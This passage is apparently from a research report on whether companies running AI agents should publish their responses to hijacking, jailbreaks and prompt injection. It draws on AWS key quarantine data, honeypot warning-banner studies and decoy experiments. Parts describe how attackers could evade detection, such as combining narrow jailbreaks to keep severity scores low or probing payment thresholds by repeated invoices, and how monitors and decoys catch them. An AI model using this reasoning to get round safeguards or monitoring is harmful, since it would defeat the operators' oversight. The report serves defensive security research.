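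Someone who wants to use a jailbreak for crime wants to avoid the response, and may try to keep his score low. This is harder than staying under the invoice agent's $10,000 threshold, because a jailbreak with little capability gain is of little use to him.

An attacker could do better by exploiting the scale's breadth axis. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores zero for breadth, so he might collect several narrow ones and use each for a different step of an attack. Anthropic's assessors can raise the level for jailbreaks that work in combination, but only if they know about all of them. An attacker wouldn't submit his jailbreaks for grading, and the scale determines how fast Anthropic acts once it knows about a jailbreak, so it doesn't help him avoid detection. Anthropic's list of the requests its classifiers block, published with the scale, is probably more useful to him.

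No one knows whether publishing the scale has changed anyone's behaviour, but the industry is moving towards publication. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system also covers a jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy.

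The White House, by contrast, announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to release it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. Secrecy makes it harder for a saboteur to work out what would alarm officials. But it also leaves a developer with no published standard to cite when it thinks, as Anthropic did in June, that officials are overreacting.

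## What published details teach attackers

Publishing part of a response policy helps an attacker only if he couldn't easily have discovered it himself. Someone who steals the invoice agent's payment token will soon find out whether the company revokes stolen tokens, because a revoked token stops working. But he might try for months without learning which oddities in the agent's behaviour make the company suspicious. People who design ciphers, software and military defences have long disagreed about how much to reveal, and their arguments help show which details a company can safely publish.

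### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. Armies had begun to send orders by telegraph, and the enemy could capture a codebook. Kerckhoffs wanted officers to rely on a key, a short secret they could remember and change at will, so that an army would need only a new key if the enemy captured its equipment.

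People often shorten this to "no security through obscurity", meaning that a defence shouldn't rely on attackers' ignorance of how it works. But Kerckhoffs only asked designers to assume that the enemy has a copy of their cipher. As the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in a comment reproduced in Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret". *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that hardly any system can do without secrets, so its designers should be careful about which ones they rely on.

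A cryptographic key is a good secret because there are too many possible keys to try, and a wrong guess doesn't tell the attacker how close he came. The invoice agent's $10,000 threshold is a much worse secret. Suppose a thief knows only that the threshold is below $100,000. He sends an invoice for $50,000, sees whether the agent pays it, and keeps halving the remaining range. After ten invoices he knows the threshold to within $100.

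But six of those ten invoices would set off the alarm, and the company would be looking for him after the first alarm. Keeping the number secret therefore gives some protection. Kerckhoffs would advise designing the policy so that it still limits the damage if the thief knows the number, for instance by holding every payment to a new supplier for a day.

### Whether openness helps both sides equally

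Kerckhoffs's principle leaves open whether publication does more good than harm. In *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argue that open discussion of ciphers has repeatedly exposed weaknesses the inventors had missed, which led to better ciphers. The usual objection is that attackers can also read what is published.

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argues in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that these two effects cancel out under certain conditions. He starts with how testing improves software. Testers find the easy flaws first, so each new flaw takes longer to find than the last. After t hours of testing and repair, the remaining flaws turn up at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the software's initial quality.

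Suppose a company publishes its code and tests it for 10,000 hours, after which an attacker would need about 10,000 hours to find another flaw. If the company had instead hidden the code from everyone, including its testers, and this made every flaw five times harder to find, those 10,000 hours would have achieved only as much as 2,000 hours of testing with the code. Someone who could read the code would then need only about 2,000 hours to find the next flaw. But the attacker can't read it either, so he would need five times as long, or about 10,000 hours, the same as if the code had been published.

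This result assumes that the software has many independent flaws, that both sides find them at random, and that the company fixes each one as soon as anyone finds it. Anderson partly aims to show what happens when those assumptions fail. Companies can be slow to make repairs, for example, and he cites research showing that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Flaws can also be related. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs were obscure for about 20 years, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon followed and the technology became largely ineffective.

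An attacker also needs only one flaw. In Anderson's extreme case, a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but there is only about a one in 1,000 chance that the attacker's is among them.

Anderson was writing about software flaws, so applying his argument to response policies is an inference, and his assumptions fit them poorly. A company's policy may have only a handful of rules, and few people except thieves have any reason to test them. The company also cannot fix a threshold the way it fixes a bug, because any limit on payments lets smaller ones through. Publishing the trigger would therefore tend to help thieves more than the company. The response might be more useful to the company than to thieves if published, because a reader could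 point out that revoking the payment token does nothing about a second login the thief has created, and the company could then change its procedure.

### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton administration, tries to explain why soldiers value secrecy much more than programmers do. His main example is a leaf-covered pit in a path, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The first trespasser may well fall in. If he survives, or a friend sees him fall, later trespassers will walk around it. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, concludes that secrecy works best when attackers can make few attempts, learn little from each and share little with one another.

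An army that storms a walled city risks many lives, so it can't attack often. The US military, by contrast, reported more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. A hacker who runs into a hidden trap can try another route and post what he has learned online. The defender can regain some surprise by replacing old traps with new ones at random. The company with the invoice agent could do this by setting a new random payment threshold every morning, so that what a thief learned from yesterday's tests would be of little use today.

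A hidden camera can stay secret much longer than a pit, because a trespasser can walk past the camera without noticing it. Swire later conceded, in a comment on security expert Adam Shostack's blog, that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. But he thought surveillance was the one clear case for keeping methods secret.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, also considers how much defenders gain from publication. They gain most when many outsiders need the information and can't be reached without telling attackers too. A company that runs one invoice agent can brief its own staff in private. But if a firm sells invoice agents to 10,000 businesses, almost anything it tells all of them about its alarms will reach some thieves. The firm should probably let each customer choose its own thresholds, so that a thief who works out the settings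 at one business can't use them at all the others.

Dave Aitel (2004) objected on a security mailing list that an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs to. Swire replied that he may not be able to if the program runs on someone else's system. Both points apply to AI agents. An attacker can buy the same commercial agent and practise prompt injections on his own copy for as long as he likes, but the victim's alarms run only on the victim's system, so he can't practise against them without risking setting them off.

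### Which parts of a policy to publish

Swire's conditions and Anderson's argument have different implications for each part of a response policy.

| Part of the policy | What a failed attack teaches the attacker | How outside readers could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| That the company responds at all | That it does | Hardly at all |
| What the response is | Which access stopped working, and which didn't | By pointing out access that it misses |
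| What triggers it | That one action was too much | Very little, because any threshold permits something |
| How the company detects attacks | Often nothing | By finding blind spots, which thieves could also use |

The company loses almost nothing by publishing the first of these. It can usually publish the second too, since anyone who sets off the response will see most of it. But it shouldn't include enough detail to reveal a gap it knows about and can't close, such as a route to its customer data that it can't cut off quickly.

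The trigger is harder to judge because the value of keeping it secret depends on how risky it is for a thief to test. If a false payment leads to an investigation, each test is risky and the threshold is worth hiding. If the agent only refuses large payments and lets the thief try again, the thief will soon find the threshold, so the company gives away little by publishing it.

Publishing detection methods can teach attackers how to avoid them. Without those details, a thief whose payment fails may not know whether the amount, the bank account, the time of day or the wording of the invoice gave him away. Where monitoring is too thin to deter anyone if kept secret, Lazear's model gives the company a reason to announce which area it is watching, but the company can do that without revealing its methods.

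### Amazon's quarantine of leaked keys

The closest real example of a published containment rule comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud service. When AWS finds that a customer has leaked an access key, it attaches a ready-made set of restrictions to the user who owns the key. Anyone can read these restrictions online. AWS created the first version in August 2020 (AWS, 2020), added a second in April 2021 (AWS, 2021), and added a third in August 2024 (AWS, 2024). A company might well give an AI agent this kind of key, but most of the leaked keys probably have nothing to do with agents, so any lesson for agents is an inference.

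The third version, which AWS last edited in March 2026, blocks about 100 kinds of action. The key can no longer start servers, create new users, run AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service, or read or delete stored files. It also can't remove the quarantine from its own user. But it can still do anything else its owner had allowed.

AWS explains that it leaves the key working to avoid disrupting its customers' systems. A shop's website may depend on a key that someone posted online by mistake, and cancelling the key could take the site down. AWS therefore blocks the actions it considers most open to abuse, opens a support case, emails the customer and offers help with deleting the key. According to the published description, the main aim is to limit unauthorised charges without affecting what the customer already has in the account, which is a narrower aim than keeping a thief out.

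In 2023, researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deliberately leaked AWS keys on GitHub. According to their report, *CloudKeys in the Air* (2023), AWS applied the quarantine within two minutes, and an attacker's program began exploring the account about four minutes later. The researchers then removed the restrictions to see what the attacker would do next. The program made more than 400 requests in seven minutes and started large servers to mine cryptocurrency.

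Unit 42 says the quarantine would have stopped this attack, but it also found 474 mining machines over about five weeks, apparently on other victims' accounts. The attackers probably used keys that AWS hadn't noticed, rather than finding a way around the quarantine rule. Dark Reading's *'Elektra-Leak' Attackers Harvest AWS Cloud Keys in GitHub Campaign* also gives this explanation, although its summary describes the attackers as evading Amazon's quarantine.

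Nobody had published a list of Unit 42's decoys, but the attacker seems to have learned from experience. Unit 42 believes that he kept a list of accounts that repeatedly leaked keys and avoided those accounts, presumably because he suspected a trap. The researchers had to create new accounts at random to keep him interested, much as Swire recommends digging new pits.

Nothing in these observations suggests that the published rule discouraged him. Unit 42 traces the campaign back to at least December 2020, four months after AWS created the first version of the quarantine, and in 2023 he was still trying keys that AWS had already restricted. Like other programs that collect leaked keys, his could try another key with almost no effort. The rule may have led him to look for keys in places AWS checked less carefully, but Unit 42 could only speculate about where the other victims' keys came from.

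### The later gaps in the quarantine

Thieves also found ways to make money that the early rules didn't cover. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) describes thieves running up bills on AI models available to the victim's account, mining cryptocurrency through little-known Amazon services, and sending spam through the victim's email service. On 2 October 2024, AWS added about 29 actions to the policy's list of blocked actions, including five related to hosted AI models. An outside project that tracks changes to Amazon's policies recorded the update that day.

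By 2026 AWS had been publishing the rule for six years, but many leaked keys still worked. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports on 64,024 keys that the company's scanners had found in public since August 2022, all of which worked when first found. On 10 August 2026 Truffle Security retested the 10,616 keys for which it had complete credentials, and 88 per cent still worked. Of the keys that still worked, 768 gave full control of a corporate account.

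For the 88 per cent figure, Truffle Security counted keys that could log in, not thefts. A quarantined key still works by design, so the figure does not measure how often the quarantine fails. Many of the keys belonged to accounts that their owners seem to have abandoned. Among accounts whose spending the company could read, the median cost was three cents in July. But a thief could still run up a large bill on an idle account, and only 9.5 per cent of the accounts whose budget settings the company could read had any spending alert.

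### Did publishing the rule help thieves?

The quarantine's record may be mixed because thieves read the list and moved to whatever it left out. Their spread to little-known services before October 2024 fits this explanation, but they could have moved there without seeing the list. Clark suggests that these services attracted them because victims were less likely to be watching there. He does not say that the stolen keys were in quarantine, and if they weren't, the list would not have limited what the thieves could do.

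Research on software flaws offers better evidence that publication can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws that they disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. But a newly published flaw gives attackers a way in that they may not have known about, while the AWS list mainly shows someone who already has a key which requests AWS will refuse. He can find that out by making the requests, and at the speed of the program Unit 42 watched, he could try 100 kinds in less than two minutes.

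The other explanation, which has stronger evidence, is that the quarantine is a limited response whether or not AWS publishes it. It doesn't apply to root keys, which are the most powerful. AWS can attach the restrictions to users, groups and roles within an account, but a root key belongs to the account itself, and nobody can reduce what it can do. Root keys made up 526 of the 768 keys that gave full control of a company's account.

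AWS also has to find a leaked key before it can restrict it. Truffle Security found the quarantine on 929 of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to ordinary users, or 12 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because Truffle Security could list the restrictions on only 1,157 of those users. It says that quarantined users are overrepresented in this group, so nobody outside AWS knows how much higher the true share is.

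Even when AWS finds a key, the owner may do nothing. Of the 929 keys in quarantine, 112 carried the original version of the restrictions, which AWS stopped applying in 2023. AWS had therefore told those owners about the leak at least three years earlier, yet the keys still worked. After these findings, an AWS spokesperson said in ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026) that the company notifies affected customers and uses quarantine to reduce their risk without disrupting their systems. That policy is reasonable for the first week after a leak, but after three years the owner has probably forgotten the key or left the company, and revoking it would be unlikely to disrupt much. AWS could announce that it will revoke any quarantined key after a year unless the owner objects, which would give thieves no useful information.

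Finally, the list leaves a lot out. According to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, the cloud economist Corey Quinn argues that someone with a quarantined key can still do serious and sometimes lasting damage. He bases this on reading the policy and has not demonstrated an attack. A thief could read the policy in the same way, which is a real drawback of publishing it. But because the policy is public, Quinn could criticise it openly, customers have a chance to protect themselves, and AWS can close the gaps he describes. If AWS had kept the list secret, the gaps would still have been there, and thieves could have found them by trial.

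AWS has never tried keeping the rule secret, so none of this proves that publishing it did no harm. AWS could learn more by comparing its records of what thieves do with quarantined keys just before and just after it edits the list of blocked actions. If thieves move to unlisted actions within hours, they are probably reading the list or testing the limits automatically. Switching only after their first requests are refused would suggest testing.

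### What Anthropic's classifiers block

In July 2026, after Claude Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests that the model's classifiers should and should not block. The list is closer to a published trigger than the AWS rule, because it describes what sets off the safeguard. It covers misuse by people with their own accounts, not how Anthropic would respond to a hijacked agent.

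Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It wants to block all "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, because they help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" includes breaking into systems to test their security, which professionals routinely do for legitimate reasons. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to confirm who is asking. It expects to allow many "low-risk" requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. It aims to allow "benign" work like debugging, installing security updates and fixing known flaws.

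Anthropic says it wants to start a discussion among researchers, companies and governments about where to draw these lines. Security firms can also use the list to check whether Fable 5 is likely to refuse their work before they pay for it. Outsiders can use it to judge whether a reported jailbreak made the model do anything Anthropic had meant to prevent, which was a large part of the argument in June. Like the severity scale, the list supports Anthropic's side of that argument, because it classifies fixing simple flaws as benign.

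A criminal may learn more from reading that requests resembling routine maintenance usually get through, and that these classifiers don't cover fraud or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, than from the model's unsurprising refusal to write ransomware. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some topics outside the list but doesn't name those topics. A reader also can't tell from the list how the model will treat a particular request. One boundary between allowed and blocked requests depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw, so it will move as those models improve. Anthropic also warns that it may change the classifiers.

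He could have learned much of this by trial and error. Amazon's researchers found their workaround in June, before Anthropic published anything of the kind, and the UK AI Security Institute's automated search for jailbreaks uses only a model's replies. Every visible refusal reveals a little about where the boundary is, and someone who finds a way past it can share the wording with others. Secrecy about what the classifiers block is weak protection on all three of Swire's conditions.

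But an attacker who tests the model himself may get his account banned after a long series of refused requests about malware. Anthropic has not published figures on how many attempts it would take to map the boundary, so it is hard to say how much work the list saves him. The list probably saves a beginner more work than an expert, who would still have to test the exact wording of his requests.

Besides the classifiers, Anthropic mentions other safeguards, including access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Offline monitoring can examine how people use the model without blocking anything at the time. A user can tell when a classifier has stopped him, but the model's replies don't show whether the monitoring has flagged him. Anthropic's list doesn't describe what the monitoring is meant to detect.

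## Experiments in which computer intruders were warned

In 2011, researchers at the University of Maryland began the closest thing to a direct test on computer attackers. They let intruders break into hundreds of computers and showed some of the intruders a warning. The intruders attacked ordinary computers, so any lesson for AI agents is an inference.

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, used honeypots, which are computers set up to be attacked, with no legitimate users. Each machine rejected between 150 and 200 password guesses, then let the intruder in by creating an account with the last password tried. On some machines, the intruder then saw a banner warning that unauthorised users could face criminal penalties and that the university monitored the system and might give evidence to the police. The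 other machines showed no warning. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502.

The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave at once or come back less often. Vetterl (2020), who later repeated the experiment, reports in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things* that the warning more than doubled the rate at which intruders left during the first intrusion on each machine, and raised it by 29 per cent over all intrusions. If intruders leave at a steady rate, a 29 per cent increase would cut an average visit of ten minutes to just under eight. The warning shortened repeat visits less on machines with faster connections, which are presumably worth more to someone who wants to use them to attack other computers.

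In what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, offenders reduce the length, frequency or seriousness of their offences to lower the risk of being caught, but don't stop offending. A drug dealer, for example, may refuse customers who might be undercover police. The researchers quoted in Sankin's *Study says a simple 'please don't' can actually ward off hackers* suggest that few intruders left immediately because, after the work of breaking in, they may have wanted to look around whatever the banner said.

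Shortening an intrusion helps a company only if the intruder needs the time. If a thief gets an AI agent that handles invoices to pay him in the first minute, ending the intrusion early doesn't prevent the theft.

### What warned intruders did

Later experiments recorded what intruders typed as well as how long they stayed. *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) looked at commands for exploring a machine and for changing who could use its files. A warning made intruders with ordinary accounts less likely to enter such commands, but not intruders with administrative control. A summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance lists no significant effect for intruders as a whole. That weakens the finding, because researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. If the finding does apply to AI agents, warnings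 may not deter hijackers, because someone who hijacks an agent that pays invoices gains its power to make payments and so is more like the intruders with administrative control.

The wording of the warning may matter too, although the evidence is thin. In an experiment on a Chinese university's network, some intruders saw an appeal to their conscience, some a legal threat and some a vague threat. Jones found that the moral appeal generally reduced the number of commands they entered. Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017) report in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* that her results also showed that both threats increased it. They used the same data to test whether warned intruders were quicker to check who else was on the machine and what it was running. Only one of their 36 comparisons was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Howell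 and colleagues suggest that some intruders may have been unable to read the messages. *Who Are You?* (Smith, 2017) tested messages telling intruders that someone had noticed them, and most of the changes Smith expected did not appear.

Some warned intruders seem to have stayed and become more careful. Maimon's *Evidence Based Cyber Security Suggestions and Recommendations for Building Cyber Resiliency* describes an experiment on 190 machines. Intruders tried to cover their tracks on 57 per cent of the machines with no sign of surveillance, 72 per cent of those with a surveillance banner, and 78 per cent of those with both a banner and monitoring software. The result may not be reliable, because Maimon also reports a comparison that found no significant difference between machines with and without a banner. But opponents of announcements predict this kind of harm, since an intruder who hides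 his tracks is harder to investigate.

The largest effect in this research came from the apparent presence of an administrator rather than from a written warning. In another of Maimon's experiments, machines on which an administrator appeared to be logged in had about four intrusions each on average, compared with 18 on machines where nobody else was logged in, though Maimon's slides don't give a significance test for the difference. The apparent presence of an ordinary user did not reduce intrusions. *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots for Characterizing Attackers Behavior* (Sobesto, 2015) found that 95 per cent of the attackers in one experiment checked who else was using the machine, although a program could have been doing the checking. Maimon's result still fits the earlier argument about credibility, because an intruder can see that an administrator is logged in, whereas anyone can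 put up a banner.

Sobesto, a co-author of the original banner study, also examined the attacks that intruders launched from the Maryland machines against other computers. He concluded that "it appears that deterrence does not work" on them.

### Whether anyone read the banner

Maimon believed that the intruders were people "sitting in front of a computer" rather than botnets, which are networks of infected machines that act automatically (Roberts 2014, *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion*).

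Vetterl tested this belief by repeating the experiment on the same university's network for a year from June 2018, with 410 compromised machines and 3,795 intrusions. Some machines showed the original warning, some showed nothing, and some showed meaningless Latin text of the same length as the warning.

| Increase in the rate at which intruders left | Warning | Meaningless text |
|---|---|---|
| First intrusion on each machine | 16% | 6% |
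| All intrusions | 38% | 50% |

None of these increases was statistically significant, but the results don't fully support Vetterl's conclusion that warning banners have no deterrent effect. The results for first intrusions are precise enough to make another doubling very unlikely. But the estimate for all intrusions is larger than the 29 per cent in the original study, and too imprecise to rule out a real effect. The better evidence against deterrence is that meaningless text did about as well as the threat, so even if the warning did shorten visits, its meaning may not have been the reason.

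Vetterl's explanation is that most of the intruders were programs. After guessing a password, a program searches the computer's reply for the symbol that shows the computer is ready for a command. A simple program may read only the first few hundred characters. If a 609-character banner comes first, the program never reaches the symbol and gives up, whether the banner contains a legal threat or nonsense.

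The records support this. Nobody typed anything in 95 per cent of the intrusions, and the other 176 came from only 25 internet addresses. Some programs would not have received the banner, because they sent a single command without opening the kind of session that displays it. In a separate year-long test at Cambridge, Vetterl asked everyone who logged in with a correct password to type the number 5. The request appeared 78,493 times, and 99 intruders complied. Vetterl invited those 99 to take a survey about why they broke into computers, but only four looked at it and none completed it.

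The original study may have involved more people than this suggests, because automated internet attacks changed a great deal between 2011 and 2018. Sobesto compared typing rhythms on some of the Maryland honeypots and identified 39 attackers behind 73 addresses, so some of the intruders were certainly people. But other studies that seemed to confirm the banner's effect may have the same problem. In one by Stockman and colleagues, which Vetterl describes, the average intrusion lasted 15 seconds with a banner and 23 seconds without. Few people could read a legal notice and do much else in that time.

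### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study avoided this problem by recruiting its attackers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports that 139 professionals who attack organisations to test their security each spent a day attacking a simulated company network, and it analyses 123 of them.

Every tester had a separate copy of a network with 50 real machines. About half the copies also contained 50 decoys, which looked like real machines in a network scan but couldn't be broken into. Some testers read a notice that "There may be deception on the network." The researchers assigned the decoys and the notice at random, so some testers received the notice when their network had no decoys.

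| | Neither | Notice only | Decoys only | Decoys and notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Alerts from one well-known attack on real machines (average) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Successful attacks that testers reported (average) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Testers who copied out valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The well-known attack is EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Microsoft's file-sharing software. Testers who faced decoys and knew there might be some made the least progress on all three measures. Every tester on a network with decoys set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, so a defender could have known about the intrusion early.

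The evidence that the decoys slowed the testers is firmer than the evidence that the notice added to the effect. On networks with decoys, testers who had read the notice took about 12 minutes on average to touch a decoy, compared with 21 minutes for the others. They set off more alarms in total, but only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the notice made testers hunt for the deception, which wasted their time. The smaller number who tried to log in could instead mean that the notice helped some testers avoid the decoys. But testers who had read it also aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys, which supports the researchers' explanation. One tester, who complained that the notice "really screwed with my head", recognised some of the decoys but also mistook several real machines for fakes.

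Without decoys, the notice had no statistically significant effect on any measure of progress. Testers who received it reported fewer successes than those who did not, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. A few blamed their failures on decoys that were not there, and one wrote that the network "was filled with deception". The researchers suspect a bluff would work better on a real network, where ordinary faults and mistakes would give attackers more to be suspicious about, but their experiment gives little reason to rely on one.

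The notice was vague, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect decoys to be less effective if a company reveals which decoy product it uses or where the decoys are. This supports the earlier advice to announce a defence but withhold its details. The company with the invoice agent could plant false supplier records and payment tokens that serve only to raise an alarm, then announce that it uses decoys without identifying them.

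The study doesn't show whether the notice would have discouraged anyone from attacking. The testers had agreed to attack this network, could not choose another one and faced no punishment. They also had only a day, while most real attackers can take longer to work out which machines are fake.

### Police advertisements

Some websites charge a few tens of dollars a month for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's site with traffic until it stops working. Customers need almost no technical skill. For about six months from late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for advertisements warning young people who searched for these services that such attacks were illegal.

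Ben Collier and colleagues studied the campaign in 2019. NSCR's *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a review by a Dutch crime research institute, reports that attacks in Britain had been rising and then levelled off. Attacks kept rising over the same months in the United States, where the agency did not advertise. This makes it more likely that the advertisements worked, although something else might have changed in Britain at the same time. The police did not randomly choose who saw the warnings, and one campaign in one country is limited evidence.

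NSCR also describes an experiment in which a warning halved the number of visits to a website offering barely legal pornography. Like the police advertisements, the warning reached people while they were still deciding what to do. Many of them were probably not committed offenders, and some may not have known that what they were doing was illegal or close to it. A warning can tell such people something new, but a professional thief already knows that theft is illegal.

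For AI agents, the closest equivalent to these customers may be people searching online for ready-made jailbreaks. A developer could advertise beside those searches that it closes the accounts of people who use jailbreaks.

### Applying the results to AI agents

The Maryland banner threatened prosecution but did not mention cutting off access, and the researchers let intruders keep using a machine for up to 30 days. Anyone who came back after seeing the warning would have learned that nothing had happened to him. The banner experiments therefore tested a threat of punishment that intruders had reason to doubt, while an operator that revokes access relies mostly on denial. The Tularosa study is closer to that situation because its decoys did make attacks less likely to succeed.

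Timing is another difference. An intruder saw the banner only after guessing the password, but an operator hopes that an attacker will read its policy before starting. A warning might have more effect at that stage, or none if attackers never read it. Someone who emails a poisoned invoice doesn't log in to anything, so he would not see a banner on the company's login screen.

The intruders were also mostly opportunists who scanned the internet for any machine with a weak password. START's *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers* reports that Maimon thought the findings would apply to most computers, but not to those of governments and financial institutions, which attract more sophisticated hackers. The thieves who spent months getting into Binance were among these more sophisticated hackers.

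The programs that ignored the banner in 2018 could not understand it, but an attacker today can use an AI agent that reads everything it finds. The agent might refuse to continue after seeing a legal warning, or it might use a published threshold to plan its payments. None of these experiments involved an attacker using such an agent, so they can't show which is more likely.

### A test with decoy agents

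Researchers could test announcements directly by creating decoy invoice agents for fictitious companies. Each agent would have a mailbox, a false customer database and an account at a simulated bank. Researchers would publish the address to which suppliers send invoices, and leak a working token for each agent in the sort of place where thieves look for them. They would then assign each agent one of these notices at random:

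| Notice | What it would test |
|---|---|
| None | How often attackers target an agent with no announcement |
| Instructions on formatting invoices, as long as the other notices | Whether any extra text changes behaviour, as in Vetterl's experiment |
| The company monitors its agents and responds to hijacking | The effect of a general announcement |
| The company automatically stops payments and revokes the agent's tokens | The effect of naming the response |
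| The same, with the trigger: any payment above $10,000 to a new supplier | Whether the trigger helps attackers |

The notice would appear on the page that tells suppliers how to send invoices, in the agent's automatic replies, and beside the leaked token. The researchers would record who opened it. But their main comparison should include every agent, even those whose attackers never saw the notice, because an operator needs to know the effect of publishing a policy, including how often attackers miss it.

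For each notice, half the agents would carry out the response described in the last two notices, and the rest would only record what the attacker did. This design borrows from the Tularosa study, which varied the decoys and the notice separately. It would show whether an announcement works without a real defence behind it, and how soon attackers detect a bluff.

The researchers would count the attempts on each agent, including agents that nobody attacked, and measure how long each attack lasted and how much simulated money the attacker took. They would also record the attackers' methods, including any switch from payments to data. If thieves learn from the published trigger what to avoid, their payments should cluster just below $10,000 only on the agents that publish it. If the notice deters people, agents with the general announcement should receive fewer attempts than agents with the formatting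 instructions.

Displacement is harder to measure, because an attacker who leaves one decoy may go to a company outside the experiment. The researchers could group the fictitious companies by line of business. In some groups one company in five would announce a response, and in others four in five would. If companies without an announcement suffer more attacks when most of their competitors have one, attackers are probably moving from one company to another. The researchers would need to recognise the same attacker at different companies, perhaps from the bank account he asks the agent to pay or the wording of his hidden instructions. Internet addresses alone would not be enough, because an attacker can use more than one (Sobesto's 39 attackers used 73).

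The experiment would have to be large. In Vetterl's study, machines without a warning had an average of 7.7 intrusions each, but the standard deviation was 26, because a few machines attracted a great many. If attacks on decoy agents were as uneven, the researchers would need roughly 450 agents per notice to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a notice that halved the number of attacks. Testing five notices would require about 2,250 agents. Vetterl had fewer than 150 machines in each group, so that study could easily have missed a large effect on how often intruders came back.

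An ethics committee would also have to approve the experiment, and the researchers would have to stop hijackers from using the agents to attack anyone else. The Chinese university experiment used a firewall for this. Blocking too much could reveal that the agents are decoys, especially to an attacker who tests whether an agent can send email.

Skilled thieves might discover that the companies don't exist, so the results would mostly apply to opportunists. A firm that sells invoice agents to thousands of real businesses could test the notice on a wider range of attackers. With its customers' consent, it could choose at random which of them publish the notice during the first six months, give all of them the same protection, and compare attempted thefts between the two groups.

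## Announced responses to theft, kidnapping and ransom

The computer intruders in the Maryland banner experiments read a threat that nobody carried out. Public policies against phone theft, car theft and kidnapping have had real consequences for offenders, who found that the phone stopped working, the car wouldn't start, or the government refused to pay. Some of these policies lasted for years and covered whole countries, so they offer more evidence than the banner experiments. None of this evidence concerns AI agents, so everything below about agents is an inference.

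### Phones that stop working

Apple added Activation Lock to iPhones in its iOS 7 update in September 2013. A thief can't set up a locked phone for a new user without the owner's Apple password, so he will struggle to sell it as a working phone. This resembles revocation, because the thief keeps the device but loses most of its value.

The officials in New York, San Francisco and London who had campaigned for such "kill switches" also announced the results. The early figures below come from MacRumors' *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft* and the later ones from AFP's *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015).

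| City | First figures, 2014 | Figures from February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | iPhone robberies down 38% | iPhone robberies down 40% |
| London | iPhone robberies down 24% | Monthly phone thefts down by half since September 2013 |
| New York | iPhone robberies down 19% | iPhone robberies down 25% |

These figures are weak evidence that the lock caused the falls. iClarified reports that police in San Francisco and London compared the six months before the update with the six months after it, so they were comparing spring and summer with autumn and winter. London's police had also increased undercover patrols, according to eTeknix's *Smartphone Theft in London Still Frustrating Police, But Slow Progress Being Made*.

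Phone theft had been unusually high too. Farrell (2015) quotes an estimate that thieves took 3.1 million smartphones in the United States in 2013, up from 1.6 million the year before. Crime often falls after such a peak even without any intervention. The next estimate, in Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015), was 2.1 million, but the survey method had changed slightly.

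The campaigners also had an interest in the result. In 2017 San Francisco's district attorney credited California's kill-switch law with a 50 per cent fall in smartphone robberies since 2013, but the law took effect only in July 2015, nearly two years after Apple introduced its lock. A commenter on Slashdot's *Do Kill Switches Deter Cellphone Theft?* noticed that the chart behind the claim covered only 2015 and 2016.

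Comparing iPhones with other phones in the same city is more informative, because patrols and the weather should affect both. Civil Service Quarterly (2014) describes how the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a British government unit, analysed phone thefts in London. In the 100 days after the update, the theft rate for Apple phones fell from about twice Samsung's to about one and a half times.

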